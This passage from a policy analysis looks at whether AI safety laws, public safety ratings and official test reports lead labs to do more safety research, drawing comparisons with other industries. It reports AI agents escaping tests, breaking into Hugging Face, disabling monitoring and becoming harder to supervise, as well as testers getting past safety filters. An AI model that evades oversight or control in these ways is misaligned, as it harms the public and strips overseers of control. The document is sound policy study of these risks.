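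The yearly audit is the biggest difference between Illinois's law and those of California and New York. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that legislators in both of those states considered requiring outside assessments but dropped the idea. CSIS found that the toughest state bills failed, while more modest ones that matched what the industry already did became law. The laws are therefore less likely to add research. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. On the day the state's House passed it, the company released a governance framework designed to fit all three state laws, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*.

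The state laws may not last, either. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override the ones it considered cumbersome. A lab can write a framework in a few weeks, but it has much less reason to begin a three-year research programme to satisfy a law that may be gone before the research is finished.

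### Do any of them require research?

None of the three state laws orders companies to do research or sets a minimum for safety spending, staff or computing. According to the California State Assembly's July 2025 analysis of SB 53, the bill did "not prescribe any particular standards" for safety plans. It required developers only to explain whether and how they dealt with catastrophic risks. The final law defines such a risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*.

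The EU Code comes closer. Its signatories must give both their own and outside model evaluators adequate computing power, staff and engineering support, and must fund their risk-management teams appropriately. The Code also recommends that evaluators get at least 20 business days of access to a model before its release.

The Code doesn't put a number on "adequate", so a company and the AI Office could disagree widely about what it requires. The invented lab described earlier spends $100 million a year on testing for dangerous capabilities and $200 million on alignment research. If the AI Office decided that the evaluators needed 50% more, the lab would have to spend another $50 million on testing. It could take that money from alignment research, which the Code's passages on resources don't protect. The evaluators might also use the extra computing to run old tests more thoroughly, which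 would add little research.

The Code's rules on accidents could have more effect. After a serious incident, a signatory must send the AI Office an analysis of its root cause, with a final report within 60 days of resolving it. If an AI agent escaped from a test because someone had set up the network badly, an engineer could find the cause in an afternoon. But if training had taught the agent to pursue a high score by any means, the lab would have to study its training methods to explain the escape, which it would not have to do under a law that required it to report only the date and the damage.

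California has since gone a little further than disclosure by requesting a specific piece of research, which SB 53 doesn't do. In autumn 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for AI agents that escape control, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

### "Trust but verify"

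SB 53 grew out of the failure of a stricter bill. In September 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. He then commissioned an expert report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which proposed a "trust but verify" approach.

Because companies know far more about their models than officials do, the state trusts them to choose their own safety methods, but makes them disclose those methods and gives officials ways to check. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government may lock in bad rules if it acts too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if it waits. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence that later laws will need.

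On this view, it would be unfair to judge the law only by how much research it has caused so far. If filings showed that no lab had a good test for sabotage, the state could fund or require one. But the argument depends on verification, which is the weaker half of SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so officials have to rely on news reports, tips from staff and their own suspicions. The advocacy group also quotes Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough".

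Legislators also narrowed the duty to report accidents. By September 2025, according to the California State Assembly, they had limited some types of reportable incident to those that caused harm. Researchers lose useful evidence as a result, because a near miss can show how a safeguard fails as clearly as a disaster does, and near misses are presumably much more common.

### The first year of SB 53

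The most visible result of SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is the published frameworks. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The timing suggests the laws had some influence, although all five companies already had frameworks by the end of 2025. Some of the new frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, properly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

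*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks shortly before the law took effect, and the median score was about 18%. The commitments were often so vague that an outsider couldn't tell whether a company had kept them. A company that copied all of its peers' best practices would have scored 54%, three times the median, so improving a framework doesn't necessarily require new research.

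Most of the other filings are not public. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. In early 2026 the office had not yet released its official reporting system and was giving companies interim contact details, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The statute requires a summary of "any assessment" of these risks, so the summary's value depends on how thoroughly the company chose to assess them.

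Ziosi and colleagues, writing in November 2026, still treat basic questions as open, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. They want California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents and to build its capacity to evaluate models, but they call the law a "critical first step". Several of the people involved have since moved to organisations with a stake in the matter: one contributor to the Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group to OpenAI.

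### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times but had told the public about only 27 of them. If that is right, the public did not know about more than 50 incidents at a single lab during the first year of a transparency law. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company itself reported these cases and that nobody has separately confirmed 80 cyberattacks.

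OpenAI may not have broken SB 53 by staying quiet. Under the law, companies report incidents to the state, not to the public, and they don't have to report deceptive behaviour that a test was designed to bring out. A September 2026 Reuters explainer carried by CNA concluded that a company may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behaviour it finds in testing if nobody has been harmed.

Bonta's two claims rest on older laws: California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful and deceptive business practices, and the law of public nuisance. Breaches of other statutes can support a claim about unlawful practices, so SB 53 could still be relevant. The state alleges that OpenAI's public assurances about safety were misleading. It is asking a court to order changes, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct, and make each defendant pay $2,500 per violation. The state would have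 to prove 400 violations against one defendant to reach the maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53, so the order to make changes is probably the bigger threat. Such an order could force OpenAI to test its agents in more secure environments, which would improve its operations more than its research.

OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major lab has identified, and that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what its models had done. Bonta's office says the company has not answered detailed questions about the incidents (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). No court has ruled on these claims.

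For safety research, the most worrying part of the complaint is its use of OpenAI's own findings, which gives other labs a reason to keep quiet about the problems they find. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta cited the company's October disclosure that agents it used internally could disable monitoring, and a research report published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

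Keeping safety research private is risky too, since Bonta also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency. A legislature could stop courts from using published safety research against the company that did it. But a company could then protect itself by publishing its worst failures as research papers, so the rule would have to protect the findings while still leaving the company liable for the accidents.

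### The EU since August 2026

Signatories were expected to follow the EU Code from August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't enforce it for another year. In the meantime, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) judged that AI companies' safety practices fell below the Code's standard, and stressed the gap between what companies published and what they did. This suggests that the Code had not transformed the industry in its first months, but it doesn't prove that signatories failed to comply, because the index also covers companies that never signed.

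The Commission's powers are so new that it has not yet enforced much. Its early work will probably be mostly requests for information, which the public may never see. Companies that refuse to sign the Code can expect more of these requests than signatories. The Commission's guidelines suggest that non-signatories explain how their own measures compare with those in an approved code, so Meta may end up doing more paperwork than if it had signed.

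Anthropic's figures could help test the Code's effect. The company measured the share of its research computing that went to safety during one week of July 2026, just before enforcement began. If that share rises at Anthropic and other signatories over the next year or two, and they report that evaluators received much of the increase, the Code would be a plausible cause. But Anthropic's baseline covers only one week, and the summer's accidents could also explain a rise.

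### Making labs disclose their research effort

None of these laws requires labs to report how much safety research they do, and adding that requirement would be a more direct approach. A government could ask each lab how much computing and how many staff it gives to alignment research, testing and monitoring, with fixed definitions to prevent the problems described at the start. Labs could file the figures with the summaries that California already collects every three months.

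Suppose three labs reported that alignment and testing used 2%, 3% and 6% of their research computing. Staff at the first lab could cite its 2% figure when arguing with management, and a minister could ask why the lab's share was so much lower than the third lab's. The lab might then raise its share, or it might relabel other projects as safety work if no auditor was checking.

Even if the figures changed nobody's behaviour, two years of quarterly reports would give governments a baseline for measuring the next law's effects, which they lacked for past measures. A government that wants to know whether its policies work should probably start collecting these figures before it does anything more ambitious.

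Current proposals focus more on how quickly AI is taking over AI research. In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. This would give Washington a closer look at that work, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. The metrics that Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed would also help track how this automation affects safety research. If AI agents made a lab's capabilities research five times as productive and its safety research only twice as productive, safety research would fall behind even though its budget had not changed.

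A proposed federal bill would require companies to report dangerous behaviour by AI systems, such as attempts to evade human oversight, before it causes harm, according to CNA. This would cover many of the near misses that SB 53 leaves out, and would give safety researchers cases to study if officials shared the reports with them.

SB 53 could already give some legal force to a promise about research. If OpenAI had put its 20% computing pledge in a framework under this law, breaking the pledge could have led to a fine. The law would also have protected members of the Superalignment team in California who reported the breach to the attorney general. But SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to include the pledge, and the risk of a fine gives companies a good reason to leave such promises out.

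### Does disclosure reward vague wording?

A lab can break a specific commitment in its framework, such as running a certain test on every model, but it can hardly break a promise of "appropriate testing." Companies with more careful lawyers may therefore commit to less in their frameworks. A company can also weaken its framework later. California's law doesn't prevent this, but it requires the company to publish major changes within 30 days.

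Supporters of these laws can reply that New York's law requires more detail than California's. An annual audit, as in Illinois, also makes vague wording harder to sustain, since an auditor has to ask what "appropriate testing" meant in practice. But the Illinois auditors will check whether companies have followed their own frameworks, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass every year. The objection is strong against California's SB 53 as it stands. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) measured SB 53 against ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague agreement. The best answer to the objection is for the state to specify what a framework has to contain.

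### Does it expose secrets?

A detailed account of a lab's safety tests could help rivals copy its methods or help criminals get past its filters. An account of how the lab uses AI in research could be even more valuable to rivals, which is why Anthropic removed so much evidence from METR's review.

Companies can already redact sensitive material from what they publish, and the state can ask for the full version in private. Illinois will do both for audits. The public will get a redacted summary, and the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency will get the full report. This deals with most of the objection if officials keep the reports secure, but it removes much of the pressure that publication was supposed to create. Customers and rival labs can't respond to a gap they never hear about, and university researchers can't work on it. Officials would need technical staff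 to notice the gap and press the company themselves.

The total amount of computing a lab uses for safety is much less sensitive than its methods. Anthropic voluntarily published its share, 6%, and it is hard to see how that figure could have helped a rival build a better model.

### Does it turn researchers into clerks?

The people who understand the tests well enough to write these documents are often the people who would otherwise be designing new tests. If a lab has to file a report every three months, and each report takes ten safety researchers two weeks, the reports take 80 weeks of work a year, or nearly two full-time researchers. That is about 1% of the capacity of a lab with 200 safety researchers, but almost a fifth for a lab with ten.

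The laws reduce this problem by requiring less of smaller companies. In California, developers with revenue of $500 million or less don't have to publish a framework or send the quarterly summaries. Large labs can hire compliance staff, and the three state laws are so similar that labs should be able to use much of the same material for all of them. Writing a report can also help the researchers, as when the staff in the earlier example discovered that they had no test for a model that disables its monitors.

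No one knows how much time labs lose this way. A company that complains about the burden could show how large it is by publishing the hours its safety researchers spend on filings, and a government could ask for that number in the same report as the figure for computing. If the hours were high, it would make sense to ask for fewer but more detailed documents, because a regulator learns more from one full account of a failed test than from four quarterly summaries reporting no change.

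## Do public ratings and official test reports change labs' behaviour?

Public ratings have led some AI companies to publish more about their models, but there is no clear case of a lab starting a safety research project to get a better grade. Ratings turn documents such as safety frameworks, which few people will read in full, into scores that anyone can compare. Labs can raise many of these scores just by writing better documents. Better documents help a lab less when a government institute tests its models, because the institute measures what the models do. But labs often hear about a flaw privately before the test results are published, so it is hard to tell whether publication changes their behaviour.

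### Who could act on a bad grade

The Future of Life Institute says its AI Safety Index aims at "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". That pressure has to come from people who can see a company's grade and act on it.

To act on a safety rating, a customer would need to know that another lab's product is safer for the customer's own purposes, and be able to switch to it. An overall grade doesn't show which product is safer for a particular use. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) says the index's grades don't certify how safely a model performs in use, because they combine technical tests with governance and transparency.

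Business customers may still influence how much companies disclose, since a firm that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of its risks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they make public. The four that sell mainly to other businesses averaged more than twice the score of the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. But Amazon, one of the four, scored slightly below the average for all 13 companies.

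Investors need to know how a lab's grade relates to its finances. They can pay less for a lab's shares if they think an F makes an expensive accident more likely, but none of the ratings includes an estimate of how much more likely.

Staff and recruits can act on a grade more easily than anyone else. A researcher with offers from two labs can choose the safer one. She would also want to know how much computing power her team would get. The transparency index gives companies a point for disclosing how they divide computing power among the teams that build a model, but none of the five big labs earned it.

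Lawmakers can use a rating even if it embarrasses no one, because it shows them what information a whole industry withholds. Wan and colleagues report that the 2023 first edition of their index contributed to the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act and to a bill in the US Congress. This may be the most important effect any of these ratings has had, though the claim comes from the people who run the index.

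### What the main ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies from public documents, news reports and a survey, and sorted it into six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, deciding for themselves which evidence mattered most. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six area grades.

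Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C, and Meta got a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The scores in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* come from SaferAI, a nonprofit that compares companies' written commitments with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. SaferAI has since updated its ratings, most recently in July 2026. The transparency index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions about what a company has made public.

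| | AI Safety Index | SaferAI's framework scores | Foundation Model Transparency Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edition | July 2026 | December 2025 | December 2025 |
| Companies | 9 | 12 | 13 |
| Criteria | 37 | 65 | 100 |
| What it scores | Safety practices in general | Written commitments | Public information |
| Highest | Anthropic, C+ | Anthropic, 34% | IBM, 95 |
| Lowest | Mistral, F | Cohere, 8% | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |

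These ratings are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's criteria and evidence for its section on safety frameworks, although its experts did the grading. The experts gave Anthropic's framework a B-, while SaferAI had given it 34%. Anthropic revised the framework between the two ratings, but the gap is probably mainly due to the experts' more generous scale. A company and its critics can each quote whichever rating suits them.

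### How much credit research earns

SaferAI scores companies on what they have written rather than what they do, but its results can still help show where research is missing. When SaferAI combined the best score that any company achieved on each criterion, the total was 75% for risk governance but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risks. One explanation it offers is that companies can copy good governance from older industries, while nobody has yet developed some of the methods they need for analysing AI risks. If so, a lab could raise its score fastest by appointing a risk officer and setting up internal audits, but it would have to do research to improve in the areas where the whole industry is weak.

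IBM's score of 95 on the transparency index has even less to do with safety research. IBM, which is not one of the five big labs, earned full marks for disclosing its training data, computing and energy use. The index does cover some safety work. Only four of the 13 companies had tested their models for risks before release and published the results at launch, and only IBM gave enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests.

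The AI Safety Index comes closest to measuring research, because it counts each company's publications on extreme risks. The count includes work on interpretability, alignment and dangerous-capability testing, but not system cards or papers about chatbots making up facts.

| Year | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | 2 | 13 | 0 |
| 2024 | 11 | 12 | 11 | 5 |
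| 2025 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 2026, to the end of May | 8 | 5 | 7 | 3 |

Alibaba Cloud published four such papers over the whole period, and the other four companies published none. The four companies in the table published 39 papers in 2024, the year the index began, and 39 in 2025, as an increase at Anthropic offset decreases at the other three. At their early 2026 pace, they would publish about 55 in a full year. This may be a real increase, but the counts up to July 2025 come from another researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, and the institute's staff may have applied his rules differently when they took over.

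These papers have little effect on a company's overall grade. Technical safety research is one of four indicators in one of six areas. If the experts gave equal weight to every indicator within an area, improving from an F to an A on research would raise a company's overall score by about 0.17. The same improvement in support for outside researchers would add another 0.17, and the evidence for that support ranges from fellowships to about $1,000 of free access to a model.

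Five of the ten indicators for information sharing cover voluntary cooperation, such as signing the Seoul commitments or answering the institute's own survey. Improving from an F to an A on those five would add 0.33 to a lab's score, twice as much as a whole research programme would. The experts choose their own weights, so the true figures could be quite different. But xAI came fourth out of eight in the winter 2025 edition without having published any papers that counted.

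Research did affect the grades for existential safety, which covers preparation for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored above the other companies in this area only because of their record of research and their support for outside researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI still got only a D+, and Google DeepMind a D, because the reviewers found that none of them had an explicit strategy for keeping such systems safe.

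### Have the scores improved?

IEEE Spectrum reported that in the first AI Safety Index, in 2024, Anthropic got a C, Meta failed and the other four companies got a D+ or lower (quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*). Anthropic has since gained only a third of a grade. Of the eight companies that appeared in both of the two latest editions, only Meta got a higher grade in the second, while three kept the same grade and four got a lower one.

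The institute kept 35 indicators from the winter edition and added two, on serious incidents and military use. It also added an expert to the panel. These changes could explain a small drop like OpenAI's, from a C+ to a C, even if the company's safety work didn't change.

Meta's rise seems to reflect some real changes. The reviewers noted that it had run more internal and external tests and published a more detailed safety framework. But Meta's grade rose even though the new framework dropped the company's strictest promise, which was to stop if a model reached the most dangerous level. The framework now tells Meta to "Develop with Mitigations" instead.

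Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also weakened their promises to pause. The ratings brought this to public attention but didn't prevent it. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the findings suggest that the labs' voluntary system has begun to weaken before governments have a lasting replacement.

Comparing the transparency index's average scores across editions can be misleading. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, and Wan and colleagues made several of the others harder. Seven companies wrote their own reports for 2025, compared with 14 the year before. Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

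The earlier rise in the average score, from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, is easier to interpret because both editions used the same questions. All eight companies that appeared in both editions improved, though OpenAI gained only one point. The main difference was that in 2024 companies could submit reports containing previously unpublished information, and on average they disclosed something new on about 17 questions. The public learned more, but the companies may not have changed any of their practices other than disclosure.

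A company can also gain points by learning how the scoring works. In 2025 the researchers sent each company its draft scores and invited a reply. The companies corrected or added to their answers, often in long email exchanges, and their scores rose by almost ten points on average. This increase was nearly as large as the final gap between Anthropic (46) and OpenAI (35).

### Did any lab act because of a rating?

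The clearest example of a rating's effect is in what companies disclose about protecting their models from theft. The study of the White House commitments found that 11 of the 16 companies had published nothing on this by the end of 2024. In 2025, eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed their security measures. The two studies cover different companies, but Wan and colleagues say their index led some companies to make new disclosures. In 2024, some companies had also set up internal procedures for preparing their transparency reports.

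These effects were all changes in disclosure, and the evidence comes from the index's own team. They also depended on companies being willing to take part. Ten of the 23 companies that Wan and colleagues contacted were not scored, including one that said its staff were too busy to write a report.

The Future of Life Institute has had mixed success in getting companies to answer its survey. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies answered for the winter 2025 edition. Five also answered in 2026, but xAI did not, for the first time since the index began, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. Its failure to answer can't explain the whole fall, because the reviewers also found serious gaps in its tests and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. If xAI had strongly feared a bad grade, it would at least have answered the survey.

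Reputation may push companies to avoid the bottom of a ranking more than to reach the top. Five of the largest AI companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all finished in the middle of the transparency index. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid very low scores but have little to gain from very high ones. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that openness depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it. A safety rating that worked the same way would encourage the weakest labs to catch up but give the leaders little reason to try something new.

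The next editions of the AI Safety Index could provide a better test. Reviewers for the July 2026 edition complained that no company had tested its flagship model in a human uplift trial, which compares people who use the model with people who don't. If several labs run such trials soon and mention the criticism, that would be good evidence that a rating had led to research.

### What official test reports add

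Suppose a government institute reports that its testers got past one lab's bioweapons filter in 20 minutes and needed ten hours to get past a rival's. To improve its result, the first lab would have to build a better filter, which might require research. Rewriting its safety framework wouldn't help. A bank or a potential recruit could understand the comparison without knowing anything about risk management.

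Official test reports put pressure on a lab only if they name it. UK AISI has evaluated individual models, including Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and also publishes a Frontier AI Trends Report on the field as a whole. A finding that filters are generally weak can help a minister decide what to fund or regulate, but each lab can assume that its own filters are not the weak ones.

Even a report that names a model may not embarrass its developer. A test showing that the model can break into computer networks is a safety warning, but it is also evidence to customers that the model is very capable, so the lab may be happy to see it published. Results about safeguards create more pressure, because no company wants to be known for a filter that fails.

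The effect of publication itself on labs is hard to measure. In the clearest accounts of labs changing something after official tests, which OpenAI and Anthropic published in September 2025, the repairs followed findings that the British and American institutes had shared privately. The labs might have made the same repairs if nobody had planned to publish anything, or they might have hurried because they expected the flaws to become public one day. An institute could learn more by recording what each lab agreed to fix before publication, what it fixed afterwards and whether the fix passed a second test.

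A test report published at a model's public launch also comes too late to prevent accidents while the company is using the model internally. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished testing one of its models only "after some period of broad internal use".

### The risk of losing access

If a lab disliked a published result and stopped sharing its models, a government institute would lose the chance to find flaws in them privately, which is the part of its work with the best evidence of success. If publishing led labs to fix a few more flaws but drove away one of the six labs an institute worked with, the public could easily end up worse off.

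METR's experience with Anthropic suggests that a tester can criticise a lab and keep its access. But Anthropic wants a reputation for safety, and a lab that cares less about having one might react differently to a government tester.

An institute could agree on the rules for its reports before it sees any results. It could publish the same few measurements for every lab, give each lab a fixed period to repair flaws before publication, and keep dangerous details secret. The report would also name any lab that refused to take part. These rules would make it harder for labs to withdraw quietly after a bad result, and for the institute to soften its findings to please a particular company.

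### Should a government rate labs itself?

Some governments already rate restaurants and hospitals, and a government could grade AI labs too. It can demand information that a charity can only request. But a government may buy from the labs it grades, want them to beat foreign rivals, or be suing them, as California is suing OpenAI. People would suspect that politics influenced the grades. A lab with a good grade could also present it as official proof that its models were safe.

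Private raters have more freedom than governments to take a position. One indicator in the AI Safety Index is whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A charity can reasonably include this in its rating, but a government that did so would be marking companies down for disagreeing with a policy.

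Funding several independent raters would avoid some of these problems, especially if the grants lasted long enough that a rater could publish findings a minister disliked without losing its income. But more money would not necessarily make the ratings much better. The 2025 transparency index took its team a year, but part of that work is getting cheaper. For six companies that did not submit reports, the team built an AI agent to search for public information. For each company, the agent found information the researchers had missed on an average of 13 questions, and missed information they had found on an average of eight. The researchers still had to check everything it found.

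The bigger problem is that raters can see only what companies disclose, which neither more staff nor a better AI agent would fix. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it struggles to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that says little about its practices, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true.

A government could improve public ratings by publishing audited figures for the computing and staff that each lab gives to safety. This seems a better first step than an official grade, because the government would not have to decide how much each kind of work is worth. The Future of Life Institute could use the figures to measure effort instead of counting papers, and a researcher with two job offers could compare how much computing each lab gives its safety teams.

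## What happened when other industries faced these measures?

Governments have used disclosure, ratings, rewards and legal requirements on polluters, restaurants, hospitals, drug companies and car makers. They most clearly got new research when they specified the study or result they wanted, and rewarded companies for delivering it or penalized them for failing to. Disclosure and ratings often changed what companies did, but later researchers have cast doubt on the best-known success, and one rating system seems to have harmed the sickest patients.

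### Publishing pollution figures

Since 1987, US law has required many industrial plants to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. The government publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory, but the reporting requirement doesn't limit releases. A law that required AI labs to report how much computing power they use for safety research, without setting a minimum, would work in much the same way.

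The inventory's first emissions figures came out in 1989. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that shares in the reporting companies fell that day by more than the market's movements would predict, an average loss of $4.1 million per company. Journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher figures. The economists Konar and Cohen later found that companies whose share prices fell sharply went on to reduce their emissions. Reported emissions eventually fell by about 45%, and many people, including Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) officials, gave the inventory much of the credit.

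The Toxics Release Inventory may deserve less credit for reducing pollution than it gets. Bui's *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* points out that the evidence came mainly from studies of share prices. A falling share price shows that investors learned something, but not that the disclosure led a plant to cut its pollution. Many of these plants also had to obey ordinary pollution rules, which could have reduced toxic releases even without the inventory.

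Investors didn't respond consistently either. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* found that investors rewarded electric utilities for lower emissions but didn't punish them for higher ones. With chemical companies, they punished higher emissions but didn't reward lower ones.

Companies also produce their own figures, which are often estimates. If a plant reports 100 tonnes one year and 70 the next, it may have installed better equipment or just changed how it estimates. In 2006 de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with readings from government air monitors, which did not always show the large reductions that companies had reported. An AI lab could similarly report more safety research without doing more, by relabelling some of its existing projects as safety work.

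### Grades in restaurant windows

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county passed a law on hygiene grades, and from January 1998 inspectors gave each restaurant a card with a letter grade to display in its window. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but restaurants had not displayed the results to customers.

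Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, matched inspection results with tax records for over 13,000 restaurants. Before the hygiene grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A took in about 5% more revenue than those with a B. The cards also raised inspection scores by about 5%. Because inspectors might have become more generous, Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions for food-related illness, and found that the cards had reduced them by about 20%.

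This became the standard example of disclosure that works. Nearly 30 places around the world, including New York City and South Korea, adopted restaurant grades after the study came out. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators had cited the result on illness in 61% of the debates it identified.

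Ho and his co-authors then re-examined that result with much more data. The original study had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. The longer record showed that just before that period, Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, mostly because of contamination at a single egg ranch. Illness fell across the region as the outbreak ended. Neighbouring Orange County never introduced grades, but its salmonella cases fell at least as much as those in Los Angeles.

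| Salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the Southern California counties outside Los Angeles, they found nearly the same "effect" of grading, although none of those counties had changed its grading policy. The effect disappeared when they compared Los Angeles with those counties. Their estimates are too imprecise to rule out some benefit.

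In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) accepted that the fall in Los Angeles was not significantly different from the fall in the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles law might have improved hygiene in the surrounding counties too. Ho and colleagues had tested for this and found no significant sign of it. The outbreak seems the better explanation, because illness had been falling for several years before restaurants posted grade cards.

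Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores, so those findings still stand. Restaurants probably responded to the grades, but we no longer have good evidence that fewer people got ill as a result.

The same mistake would be easy to make with AI. The EU gained its powers to enforce its AI rules in August 2026, weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If European data showed a rise in safety research that autumn, people might credit the law for work that labs did because of the break-in. A fair test needs a comparable lab that had the same scare but wasn't subject to the law, and there may not be one.

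### Report cards for heart surgery

New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were. But the official data miss signs of danger that surgeons can often see, and a surgeon can improve her record by turning away patients who show them.

Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 patients with a 1% risk of death and 20 with a 10% risk. She can expect 2.8 deaths in 100 operations. If she turns away ten of the high-risk patients, she can expect 1.8 deaths in 90 operations, so her death rate falls from 2.8% to 2%. If the adjustment for patient risk misses the difference between the two groups, she will look like a better surgeon without having improved.

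In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues found that something like this happened. They compared elderly patients in the two states with those elsewhere from 1987 to 1994. They followed all heart attack patients admitted to hospital, as well as the patients who had surgery, because hospitals can choose whom to operate on but have little control over who arrives in an emergency.

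After the report cards began, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania were about 4% to 5% less ill than the trend elsewhere would predict, judging by how much hospital care they had needed the year before. Surgeons did more bypasses, but all the extra operations were on healthier patients. Heart attack patients who had been in hospital the previous year did worse. About 9.4% of them would normally return to hospital with heart failure within a year, and the report cards raised that by roughly 2.3 percentage points.

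One clear benefit was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which were probably better at treating them. Dranove and colleagues still concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. But they had only a few years of data, and hospitals may have needed longer to improve their surgery.

Later evidence is more favourable but mixed. *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* (Kelham, Wragg and Jones, 2019) reports that reviews mostly find public reporting helps and may reduce deaths, but the studies disagree so much that it is hard to be sure. For example, a study of Cleveland in *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* found that deaths fell no faster there than in the rest of the state. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) also finds modest improvements, along with signs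 that surgeons avoid high-risk patients and become less willing to try new techniques.

An AI lab can avoid tests it might fail and research questions with embarrassing answers. A rating that marked labs down for every alarming discovery would penalize the labs that looked hardest for problems. A government could avoid this by giving credit for completing a study whatever it found, as the United States does with studies of medicines in children.

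### Medicines for children

Drug companies mostly test new medicines on adults. Doctors then give many of these medicines to children without good evidence on the right dose or on whether the medicine works in children. The United States has asked companies to use the evidence they already have, rewarded them for doing new studies, and required new studies by law. Pediatric drug testing is the most useful comparison for AI safety research because each of these measures was meant to get private companies to produce knowledge they had little commercial reason to seek.

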